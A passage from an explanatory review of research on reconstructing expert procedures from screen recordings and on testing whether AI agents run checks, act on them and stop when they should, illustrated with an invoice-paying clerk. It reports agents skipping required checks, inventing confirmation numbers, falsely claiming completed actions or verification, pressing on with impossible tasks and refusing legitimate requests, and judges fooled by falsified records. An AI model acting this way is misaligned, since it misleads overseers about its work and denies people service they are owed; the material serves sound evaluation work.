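In the first step, grounding, a model looks at the screenshots before and after each click or key press and states what the person did, to which item, and in which application. The model is instructed not to invent "hidden motivations" and to write "not sure" when the evidence is insufficient. It is also asked to name the item that the action is aimed at or that the person is probably looking at, so it may have to guess at glances that the recorder misses.

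A language model then groups these events into meaningful actions and the actions into larger activities. Its instructions discourage it from describing an action as scrolling or waiting unless that was the action's purpose. The model might therefore label the clerk's scroll down to the bank details "check the bank details", or it might include the scroll in "fill in the payment form" without recording it separately.

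The next stage separates tasks that the person switched between. The clerk might start paying an invoice, answer an email about another one, and update a supplier's address before finishing the payment. The method assigns each activity to the task it fits best, or starts a new task. It keeps a short summary of each task and a list of identifiers, such as an invoice number, so that it can recognise the task in a different application. Finally, it merges tasks with the same goal.

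Jiang and colleagues tested this by cutting up 38 recordings of professional work and shuffling the pieces into mixtures of 2 to 15 tasks. The method's grouping scored 0.974 for agreement with the true one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Its most common error was to treat one phase of a task as a separate task. If it treated the clerk's visit to the supplier file that way, the description of the payment would leave out the check.

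The last stage builds two models of each task. The goal model divides "pay the invoice" into smaller goals, such as "confirm the details" and "submit the payment". The procedure model puts the activities in order, using sequences and two kinds of loop. A "for-each" loop repeats steps for several items, such as ten invoices. A "while" loop repeats steps until some condition holds. The method then combines the two models and resolves any differences in where they divide the work.

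In programming theory, any procedure can be built from sequences, loops and branches. Jiang and colleagues leave out branches because a recording shows the path the person took, but rarely the alternatives or the moment of decision. Leaving them out seems right for a single recording. If the clerk pays ten genuine invoices, the recording supports "for each invoice: open, type, pay". If a model added "if the numbers differ, phone the supplier", that branch would come from general knowledge, and a reader couldn't tell it from the steps the clerk took.

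Some checks do appear in the "while" loops. In one of the paper's examples, a person changes a website, rebuilds it and tests it until the test passes. The test is the check, and passing it is the stopping point. However, the method accepts a loop only if the recording shows repeated attempts. If a check passes the first time, as the clerk's comparison always did, it can appear only as an ordinary step.

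Decision mining can find branches because it pools many cases that took different paths. Developers could likewise combine task models from many recordings, as long as some recordings include a held invoice. Until they have such recordings, they could add a blank, such as "if the numbers differ: unknown", after each step that looks like a check and ask the clerk to fill it in.

The paper's main result is that its method reconstructs 74.9 percent of the observed steps, compared with 30.3 percent for the strongest earlier method of summarising workflows. For these figures, GPT-5.5 judged whether each part of the procedure accurately described what had happened. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the scores were 87.8 and 68.6 percent, a much smaller lead. Both judges graded only what the descriptions included, so a description could score well and still leave out a check.

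The descriptions of about 24 percent of the parts also included a step or detail that wasn't in the recording. The share was about 36 percent for parts where the person was mainly correcting errors and 18 percent for parts where the work went smoothly. The descriptions were therefore less reliable for the parts where failed checks are most likely to appear.

Verification also lowered the goal model's scores. The parts judges found incoherent were often loops of repair and verification, which have no clear end product. A simpler version of the method, which built both models in one pass, scored higher for coherence because it merged these loops into broader goals. Developers who chose a version by that score alone would therefore pick the one that hides the checks.

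The researchers also turned the task models into written instructions, called skills, for another agent. They used one successful demonstration from each of 20 groups of similar tasks and tested the agent on new tasks from the same groups. It completed 18.57 percent of them with skills from task models, 14.29 percent with skills from workflow summaries, 10 percent with skills written by human experts and 8.57 percent without any skill. The first two figures would fit 13 and 10 successes in 70 attempts, so the advantage of task models over workflow summaries could easily be luck.

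### Showing a model experts and novices

A language model may also have less to invent if it is given examples of how experts and novices handle the same problem. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used 700 short conversations, each ending with a mistake by a child in first to fifth grade. Each mistake was paired with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's alternative.

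Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and summarised their answers in three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of that strategy. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking process and compared the guidance it wrote with these steps.

They tested the guidance in two experiments. In one, GPT-4o used it to reply to 122 new mistakes. In the other, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read one kind of guidance, or none, and wrote replies of their own. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were, and its own replies also for how human they sounded. The table gives the average differences in points:

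| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Three steps from the expert interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's own, without examples | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's, from 320 conversations, limited to three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o's, from 320 conversations, in any form | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The free-form guidance from conversations beat the experts' own account by 0.246 points in the first experiment and 0.517 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. Requiring exactly three steps removed most of the advantage for the novices. The main results of the first experiment held when models from other companies did the scoring and when two recent Claude models did all of the work. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' account was better.

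To check the scoring, Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 of the replies. Overall, their ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's (0.71), but the correlation was weaker for usefulness (0.54).

The free-form guidance improved on the experts' steps mostly in tone. Novices who read it wrote clearly more caring replies, but not significantly more useful ones. The guidance told them to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60 percent of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tutoring tips from a college website worked about as well overall as the free-form guidance, although replies written with the tips were less useful.

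These findings may not carry over to the clerk's check. A model can read a tutor's encouragement in the reply, but the clerk's glance leaves no record. Every conversation also ended in a mistake, so all 700 showed what tutors do when something has gone wrong, while the clerk's 200 matching payments don't show what the clerk does in that situation. A closer equivalent would be a set of forged invoices with responses from both a new and an experienced clerk.

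The study also measured whether the guidance improved replies, not whether it described how the experts think. One of the guidance's eight steps, "Check for Understanding", tells the tutor to have the student explain the idea or solve a similar problem after trying again. The data contained only one reply to each mistake, so GPT-4o had no record of what an expert did after the student's next attempt. An expert could have asked such a question in the first reply, but GPT-4o may well have added the step from its general knowledge of teaching. The step is good advice, but a model could attribute a similarly plausible check to an invoice clerk.

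Putting expertise into words can also lose some of it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared written criteria with models trained directly on people's judgments of texts. By its measure, written criteria captured at least 85 percent of shared preferences in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. The clerk should be able to write down a rule about account numbers in full, but may not be able to explain fully why an email doesn't sound like a certain supplier. For such emails, developers might do better to train a model directly on the clerk's decisions.

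### Testing a reconstructed check

The simplest test is to show the generator the screen from a genuine payment and tell it that the clerk held the invoice. If it writes an equally confident reason for the hold, such as an unusual amount, its reasons depend more on the action than on the screen. Asking the generator to predict a hidden action would reveal less, because "pay" is the right answer for all 200 recordings.

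Another test is to withhold the cases where the check failed and use them to compare possible rules. "Hold the invoice if the account number differs from the file" and "hold the invoice if the amount is unusually large" might both fit 200 ordinary payments. Suppose the company's log also contains 50 invoices with mismatched account numbers, of which the clerk held 45, and that only five of the 50 were unusually large. The account-number rule predicts 45 of the 50 decisions correctly, while the amount rule predicts at most 10. The test should include genuine invoices too, because a rule to hold every invoice would also get 45 right.

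Developers can also ask the person in the recording, again starting with open questions. When they do show the clerk the reconstructed checks, they could mix in some decoys, which are plausible checks that the clerk can't have made. If t is the share of real checks that the clerk accepts, d the share of decoys, and A the share of reconstructed checks, the proportion of reconstructed checks that are real is roughly

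(A − d) / (t − d)

Suppose the clerk accepts 95 percent of the checks that an eye tracker has confirmed, 50 percent of the decoys and 68 percent of the reconstructed checks. Then only about 40 percent of the reconstructed checks are real. This assumes the clerk finds the decoys as believable as the generator's other inventions.

Jiang and colleagues had two people grade their task models for 20 sessions, and the graders agreed on 85 percent of judgments. But they compared the models with the recordings, so they couldn't tell whether a person had made a check that the recording didn't capture.

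Another test is to compare the checks a model reconstructs for experts and novices. Cho and colleagues told GPT-4o which replies came from experts, but this test should hide that information. Suppose the generator writes the account comparison into 95 percent of experienced clerks' sessions and 94 percent of new clerks' sessions, but the new clerks catch only half as many planted forgeries. The generator is then describing how people ought to pay invoices, regardless of who is in the recording.

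A check that fails these tests may still be worth teaching if developers label it as the model's suggestion. They could add it to the training data as an instruction, such as "compare the account number with the supplier file". They shouldn't add a result, such as "the numbers match", unless both numbers are on the screen and a program has compared them.

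## Testing whether an agent runs a check and acts on the result

An agent trained on data that includes the account comparison may still not make it, and a test of task success may not show whether it does. On genuine invoices, an agent that always pays gets the same results as one that compares the account numbers, and both policies also fit the clerk's 200 recordings. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, an agent that always pays is still right 99.9 percent of the time.

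Two studies found that agents often skipped required checks or broke rules in runs that counted as successful. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined customer-service tasks that a standard agent had passed. The agent had skipped at least one required look-up before 25.4 percent of its changes in airline tasks and 47.6 percent in retail tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) graded three agents' successful runs on similar tasks and found that between 27 and 78 percent contained a violation, such as an action that company policy forbids or an invented confirmation number.

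Some violations matter much less than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score, but the violations included adding two prices without the required calculator. Developers will learn more from measuring whether agents run the few checks that prevent serious harm than from counting every departure from procedure.

### Four measurements

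For the invoice agent, developers need to measure:

1. **Timing.** How often does the agent finish the check before it pays, which it can't undo?
2. **Relevance.** Does it consult the right fact, here this supplier's account number in the company's own file?
3. **Response.** Does the action change when that fact changes? If the agent holds a share h₁ of forged invoices and h₀ of genuine ones, its response is h₁ − h₀.
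4. **False alarms.** How often does it hold a genuine invoice? This is h₀.

The table applies them to five imaginary agents. The one that holds payments at random could have learned to do so from recordings that left out the clerk's second monitor.

| Agent | Opens the right file before paying or holding | Holds forged invoices | Holds genuine invoices | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
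| Opens the file, then always pays | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Opens the file, then always holds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Holds one payment in five at random | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Compares the numbers | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Current agents often act too early. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it. In tasks that called for one consequential action, such as a refund, when agents acted, they did so before establishing the necessary facts 37 to 67 percent of the time. When agents established the facts first, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93 percent of the time.

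*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) reports a similar result. It gave agents office requests that were sometimes unauthorised, such as paying a recipient nobody had verified. In 78.3 percent of the 1,115 violations, the agent opened a protected record before confirming that this was allowed. In only 9.3 percent, the agent gathered enough evidence but then made the wrong decision. These proportions depend partly on the choice of tasks, because 42 of the 100 restricted what the agent could read.

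An agent can also check early enough but look at the wrong thing. It might compare the account number on an invoice with the one in the payment form, which it copied from that invoice, so the numbers would match even if the invoice were forged. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in 71 of 249 failed programming runs, where the program shared an error or untested assumption with the calculations the agent used to test it.

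To measure whether an agent acts on the result of a check, an evaluator has to change the fact being checked. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, changed single facts in cancer patients' records, such as whether a tumour had been removed, and recorded whether the models' treatment recommendations changed accordingly. When the models had to look up the surgical history themselves, GPT-5.4 read the same sections of the record as the other five models but scored 0.05 out of 1, the same as when it was given the whole record. The best model scored only 0.273, so a model that reads a fact may still not use it.

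False alarms matter because an agent can avoid every forgery by refusing all payments. The 11 model configurations that Zhao and Lin tested refused or deferred between 7 and 53 percent of legitimate requests. GPT 6.2 Astra, which had the best overall score, refused or deferred 31.8 percent.

### A check that could find nothing new

An agent that checks more often isn't necessarily more careful. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) studied a check that could only repeat what the agent already knew. The agent had to open a simulated door with the right key. The task message included a current register of which keys worked and explained that the agent could open the door directly or inspect a key first.

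Yin created 48 layouts of keys and doors and ran each under four conditions. In one, the session began with the task. In another, it began with an unrelated exchange in which the user said that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood." The other two began with longer texts about penguins.

Without any earlier exchange, the agent inspected a key first in 14 of 48 sessions. It did so in 0 of 48 after the short exchange and 0 of 48 with the longer texts. The agent opened the door in all 192 sessions, so a test of task success would have missed this difference. For each layout, it used the same key with the short exchange as without any. In three of the 14 inspections, the agent had already named the working key before it looked.

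The main planned comparison, between the short exchange and a longer one, showed no difference. The 14-to-0 result comes from a second comparison that Yin had also planned. It appeared in both batches of 24 layouts, at 8 to 0 and 6 to 0.

The order of the tools in the agent's menu also affected whether it inspected a key first. In a follow-up where both available keys worked, it did so in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. Yin then asked the agent to explain its first step in four of these sessions, twice each. All eight replies gave a reason, such as caution, but none mentioned the menu, just as the shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings didn't mention position.

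These experiments used one model, with Chinese prompts and extended reasoning switched off. The inspection couldn't reveal anything new, so skipping it was sensible. The results therefore don't show that small talk makes agents skip checks they need.

Counting checks is a poor way to measure care. The 14 inspections, for example, were rituals, because their results could not have changed what the agent should do. A check is useful if its result could vary and the agent would act differently depending on it. Opening the supplier file is useful if the agent withholds payment on mismatched invoices, but it is a ritual if the agent pays them anyway.

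Lin and colleagues found behaviour close to this in a test where checking mattered. They ran three agents on 43 tasks and made one decisive record unavailable in each. The agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of the runs they completed. Of the 66 runs in which they acted, 65 included a request to the tool that should have supplied the record. Some of those requests may have come after the action, but in the others the agent asked for the record, didn't get it and acted anyway.

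### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of a task that differ only in the fact a check would reveal. For the invoice agent, developers could take a genuine past invoice and make two copies of the payment system that don't send real money. The supplier file would contain the account number on the invoice in one copy and a different number in the other. The invoice and the instruction are identical, so the agent can't tell the copies apart without looking in the file. Changing the file instead of the invoice also avoids accidental clues, such as an altered font.

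The agent passes a pair only if it pays in the first copy and holds in the second. Always paying or always holding scores zero, and tossing a coin for each copy scores 25 percent on average. Zhao and Lin scored their 100 pairs this way, and the best agent passed 59.8 percent.

The changed fact has to be consistent with everything else the agent can see. Medical professionals who reviewed 100 of Turk's altered cases judged 37 medically incoherent. One risk was that changing one part of a record could leave other parts implying the original fact, so a model might reasonably treat the change as a typing error. Developers who change the number in the supplier file should also change it in the list of past payments.

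Two further versions of each invoice would make the test more informative. In one, a different supplier's account number changes, and the agent should pay as before. In the other, the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file, but the records show that the clerk called the supplier's existing phone number on file and the supplier confirmed the new account. The agent should pay here too, so an agent that holds every mismatched invoice will fail.

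*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (2026) also includes pairs in which changing the value should not change the action. On one group of these, a model gave the same answer to both versions every time, as it should, but that answer was correct in only half of the pairs. Developers should therefore score whether each action was right as well as whether it changed.

Yin's results are a reason to shuffle the order of the tools and to run some of the tests after an unrelated conversation. The whole test is also worth repeating with an instruction that names the check without giving its result. Zhao and Lin tried this with four models on 12 tasks that restricted what the agent could read. Each model's success rate rose from between 31 and 86 percent to at least 97 percent, but with so few tasks, only one model's improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.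 If the invoice agent passes only with such an instruction, it can do the comparison but doesn't do it unprompted. Developers could then keep the instruction in the agent's prompt while they improve the training.

### Faults the agent has never seen

Suppose every planted fault in the training data changed the last four digits of an account number. The agent may have learned to compare account numbers, or only to compare their last four digits. More tests with the same fault can't distinguish between the two. The test needs faults that break the same rule in a different way:

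| Invoice in the test | In training? | Correct action | What a correct action suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four digits differ from the file | Yes | Hold | The agent learned this fault |
| One digit in the middle differs | No | Hold | It compares the whole number |
| Account number matches, but the bank's sort code differs | No | Hold | It compares the full destination |
| Number differs, and the supplier has confirmed the change | No | Pay | It knows when a mismatch is acceptable |

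If the agent holds 58 of 60 invoices with the familiar fault but only 20 of 60 with a changed middle digit, it has mostly memorised the fault. If it holds 56 of the invoices with a changed middle digit instead, it has probably learned the rule. The new faults must be ones the rule would catch. A duplicate invoice would be an unfair test, because comparing bank details can't reveal it.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests this by having AI models build a tool to review supplier invoices. The material they are given has no examples of several fault types, so they have to learn the rule by questioning a stakeholder, much as an interviewer would question the clerk. The benchmark then runs the finished tool on 60 new invoices and scores whether it flags the right ones and whether it identifies the type of discrepancy. Identifying the discrepancy matters because an agent could hold a forged invoice for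 an irrelevant reason, such as a large amount.

Developers should choose the unseen faults before training and keep them from whoever prepares the training data. They also shouldn't drop invoices from the test after seeing the results. Zhao and Lin chose one set of 42 tasks before running any model on it and didn't change the set afterward. They chose their main set of 100 partly by looking at how models performed, so they treat its results as descriptive.

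### How many invoices are enough?

Suppose an agent puts all 60 forged invoices in a test on hold. If the cases are independent, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 percent. This is the same formula used to judge when to stop collecting cases from experts. If the agent misses none of n forged invoices, the bound is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Forged invoices, none missed | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
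|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One miss in 60 raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 7.7 percent. To allow for one miss and still show a miss rate of at most 5 percent, developers need 93 forged invoices.

The bound applies to the mixture of faults in the test. If the 60 invoices contain six kinds of fault, ten of each, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 percent for any one kind. Getting the same bound for each kind takes about 60 cases of each. Running the same invoice 60 times isn't enough, because that invoice may be easy for the agent.

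*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten software fixes that agents had reported as successful, and four failed. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 12 to 74 percent.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes a larger sample than measuring the miss rate, because most real invoices are genuine. For the company with 50,000 invoices a year, a miss rate of 4.9 percent would let through two or three of the 50 forgeries, but the same false alarm rate would hold up about 2,400 genuine payments. Genuine invoices are easy to test because the company already has thousands. If the agent holds none of 2,995 genuine invoices, the upper bound on wrongly held payments falls to about 50 a year.

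Developers can compare two agents with fewer cases by giving both the same pairs and looking only at those that one agent passes and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passes such a pair. The chance that the same agent passes all six of six such pairs is then 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1 percent. With five pairs it is 6.3 percent, just above the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

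### Evidence from the payment system

Agents sometimes report checks they did not run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that agents claimed to have verified their work without relevant testing in 22 of 510 programming runs under one set-up and 32 of 510 under another. But agents often do run checks. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the records of two coding agents show that they ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps.

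A second language model that reads the transcript doesn't reliably catch an agent's false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the databases they were supposed to update. In 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed an action that hadn't happened. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could see the result independently, the figure was 3 percent. Of five language models used as judges to tell these false claims from real successes, the best scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages tended to mislead the judges.

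A better test is to look at what the agent changed. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the database before and after each run in its simulated websites and compares the copies row by row. A language model then checks that the intended change was made and nothing else changed. For a genuine invoice, the comparison should show exactly one payment to the right account. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also looks for duplicated effects, which could occur here if the agent received an unclear reply and pressed "pay" again.

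Reading a supplier file changes nothing in the database, so this comparison can't show whether the agent looked. Developers also need the tool records, which should contain the time of each request, the supplier it concerned and the reply. These show when the agent looked and whether it looked up the right supplier. Developers still need the matched pairs to measure how the agent responds to what it finds.

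The records should distinguish checks that the agent proposed from checks that ran. In another of Yin's experiments, the agent asked for two inspections at once in 12 of 48 sessions. The software allowed only one request at a time, so it rejected both and ended the session. A count of proposed checks would include these 12 sessions, although no inspection took place in them.

Testers should also judge a check's result from the tool's output, not from the agent's comment on it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) instructs graders to record that a check exposed an error when the output visibly contradicts a requirement, even if the agent didn't notice.

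Letting a grader inspect the computer helps only if the grader also has a list of what to look for. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that ignores the agent's own reasoning, writes a list of possible harms for the task, and then inspects the computer after the run. It scored 75.4 on a measure that combines how many unsafe runs a grader catches with how many of its warnings are right. The best grader given only screenshots scored 69.1. Graders that could inspect the computer but had no list scored between 29.4 and 41.7. For invoices, the clerk's interview could supply much of the list.

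The result of a check can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed records after an agent had seen them and scored its final submission. In one task, a clinic moved an appointment to a new location while the agent was booking it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 cases without further information, 2 of 16 with a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the new location. In an insurance task whose instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, the same model looked up the policy again unprompted and succeeded in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of the ten, and in nine when the current policy appeared again before approval. An invoice test should therefore include cases where the supplier file changes after the agent checks it but before the agent pays.

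Kadu and colleagues also tested their grader on falsified records of runs. In one set of 26, designed by a language model that had seen the rules but not the code, the grader accepted none as clean. A different model designed and generated the 39 falsifications in another set. The grader caught 25 of these and accepted 12 as clean, while a simple check of the logs caught only four. The grader also rejected 3 of 16 valid records. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in that set.

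An accurate tool record can still mislead if the tool leaves something out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool replies that disclosed their limitations with replies that didn't. Agents made far fewer unsupported claims when they saw the fuller replies, and language models that had approved an agent's answer usually changed their verdict after seeing those replies. For example, a supplier search might return "match found" after comparing only the company name. A tester who relied on that reply would make the same mistake as the agent, so the final comparison should use the account numbers stored in the database.

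## Testing whether an agent stops when it should

In 2025, OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model was better at clicking than at ending tasks. Its developers tested it step by step against 100 human demonstrations excluded from its training data. It got 81.9 percent of clicks and other pointer actions right, compared with 71.7 percent for OpenAI's computer-use agent. But it ended tasks correctly only 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for OpenAI's agent. Each demonstration contains many clicks but only one ending, so a model trained on demonstrations has far fewer examples of endings to learn from.

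The clerk also stops to abort a task or ask a question, not only when the task is finished. To test whether an agent does the same, developers need situations where finishing the task would be wrong. They also need to know why the agent stopped, since it can stop at the right moment only because it was about to run out of steps. An agent can also recognise that it should stop and carry on anyway.

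### Knowing when the work is done

Some newer agents are good at judging whether they have succeeded when they stop, although the evidence comes from different tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. Each agent attempted 25 tasks three times and was supposed to end each attempt by reporting success or failure. A hidden program scored each attempt, and the agent did not see the score. GPT-6 Astra ended with a correct report in 90.7 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 56.0 or 66.7 percent, depending on the software that ran it.

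Those figures favour agents that usually succeed, because a success is easier to report correctly. Astra reported 14 of its 20 failures as failures, while Opus 5 reported 26 of 79. In another 29 failures, Opus 5 hit a time or tool-call limit before reporting anything.

Desktop agents can also fail to notice that they have finished. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop software for blind users. Stopping too early, repeating an action or continuing without effect accounted for 17.6 percent of the attempts that GPT-5 only partly completed. In one spreadsheet task, an agent created the requested sheet, then kept adding more. An invoice agent with the same fault could pay a supplier several times.

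*CANDID* (2026) describes a simple remedy for stopping too early. When the agent proposes to end the task, the software samples several more proposals from the same situation and accepts the ending only if all of them agree. Suppose an agent proposes "done" 60 percent of the time when the task is unfinished and 95 percent of the time when it is finished. Four extra samples would all agree 13 percent of the time if the task is unfinished and 81 percent if it is finished. The rule would therefore block most premature endings, but also about a fifth of the correct ones. An agent whose correct ending is blocked has to do something else. Waiting would be harmless, but pressing "pay" again could make a second payment.

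### A search tool that stops working

An agent may also judge an action useless and keep doing it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using a search tool they could deliberately break. Agents answered questions using a collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. At each step, the agent could search, look up a keyword or give its final answer, up to a limit of eight actions.

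When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection, which was almost always useless. The researchers ran each question in six versions. The tool always worked in one version and always failed in another. In three more, it recovered after one, two or three failures, and in the last it began to fail at the third result. An agent could not do well in all six versions by always giving up at the first bad result or by never giving up.

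To find out how the agents judged each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy for one word, "useful" or "useless". The agent never saw this question, so the answer couldn't influence its next action. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. All but one of the models usually recognised a relevant paragraph as useful, so those models weren't simply calling everything useless.

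Yet most of the agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and used up its budget on 282 of them. When the software made it answer at that point instead, it got 114 right.

The agents might have believed that more searching would pay off, so the researchers also asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

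### Comparing agents at the same step

Counting how often an agent stops after a long run of useless results can mislead, because long runs only occur late in a session. An agent that always stops after its fifth result will seem to respond to the evidence, even if it ignores every result. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare sessions at the same step. Their time-matched contrast, Δ, is the probability of stopping when every result so far was useless, minus the probability of stopping when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful.

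Suppose an invoice agent is searching for a supplier's record and has received five results. The table shows how four imaginary agents behave in 100 sessions of each kind.

| Agent | Stops when all five were useless | Stops when an earlier one was useful | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on the evidence | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Stops by the clock | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Waits for the last action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
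| Stops once it has found something | 10 | 40 | −0.30 |

The researchers combine the differences after three, four, five and six results, and leave out the final action, when the agent has to answer or fail. If a step has n sessions of one kind and m of the other, its difference gets the weight nm/(n + m). Suppose the first agent's difference is 0.10 after four results, from 50 sessions of each kind, and 0.30 after five, from 100 of each. The weights are 25 and 50, so

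Δ = (25 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.30) / 75 = 0.23

An agent that has already found something useful may have good reason to answer, so a negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore fitted a second model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from the effect of the current run of useless ones. Each further useless result should have raised the smaller agents' chance of answering, but it lowered that chance by one or two percentage points.

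### What changed the stopping

The researchers then gave the agents various kinds of help. The table shows Δ for the four models they ran on their own computers.

| Help given | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Number of actions left | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| "Stop after five useless results" in the prompt | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
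| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Software enforces the rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Telling the three smaller models how many actions they had left made them answer more often, but mostly on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget from eight actions to 16, these models still typically answered on the last one. They made about twice as many searches on a failing tool and got no more answers right. Yet with the original budget, they did about as well as under the enforced rule, or better. Measuring only success would therefore not have revealed that they were deciding when to stop by how many actions were left.

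Letting a model reason at length before each action also made it stop earlier, but not at better times. When its tool was failing, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode answered from memory on 97 percent of questions. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47 percent of questions.

Only enforcement made every model's stopping depend on the evidence. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except giving an answer. This guarantees a positive Δ, so the improvement in success is more informative. Averaged over the six versions, success rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the four models in the table. Claude Sonnet 5, the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without enforcement, gained 11 points when the tool failed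 throughout, but its average gain could have been due to chance. The main pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task.

The rule has to suit the tool. The researchers chose a limit of five because it worked best in practice runs where the tool recovered after at most three failures. When the tool instead recovered after five, the rule lowered success by about 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B, because it made the models stop just before the tool started working.

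An invoice agent would also need a different final action. Guessing from memory is harmless in a quiz, but an agent that gives up on the supplier file and pays anyway has skipped the check. When it gives up, the software should let it only hold the payment or ask a person.

### Taking away a necessary tool

Another way to test whether an agent stops is to give it an impossible task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) creates such tasks automatically with a method called FeasiGen. Several strong models first attempt a task with a fixed set of tools, and FeasiGen then removes the tools that every successful run used. This turned 1,036 of 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks into impossible ones. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7 percent were impossible.

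The agent has to decide whether a task is feasible before starting it. The main score is the false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks that the agent attempts anyway. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the nine main models, at 23.5 percent, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 73.9 percent. Agents that failed to stop used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as agents that stopped early.

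Splitting the work between one model that plans and another that carries out the plan reduced the false continue rate to as low as 2.6 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning reveals missing tools before any work begins. However, an agent that refused every task would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the pairs had better judgment.

Developers could test the invoice agent by removing its access to the supplier file and checking whether it still pays. But FeasiGen would remove the file only if every successful run had opened it. If one careless agent paid a genuine invoice without opening the file, the method would treat the file as optional, just as a filter for successful demonstrations would. Developers should use the clerk's interview as well as successful runs to choose which tools to remove.

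### Trouble that appears midway

Some reasons to stop appear only after work has started. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of office and technical tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. In 166 pairs, the reason to stop is in the instructions or the list of tools. In the other 97, the agent discovers it while working, for example when a tool fails or two records contradict each other.

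The scoring uses both the record of the agent's actions and a language model's reading of its final message. For tasks that change something, the agent must avoid the forbidden action and say that it has stopped. As with the matched pairs for testing checks, the agent gets credit only if it handles both versions of a task correctly.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent and GPT-5.5 52.5 percent. All three are older than the strongest models available in late 2026. On average, the 17 models handled 80.6 percent of the ordinary tasks correctly but only 59.1 percent of those that required stopping. They did worst on conflicting evidence, the category closest to the clerk's mismatch, where they passed an average of 28 percent of pairs.

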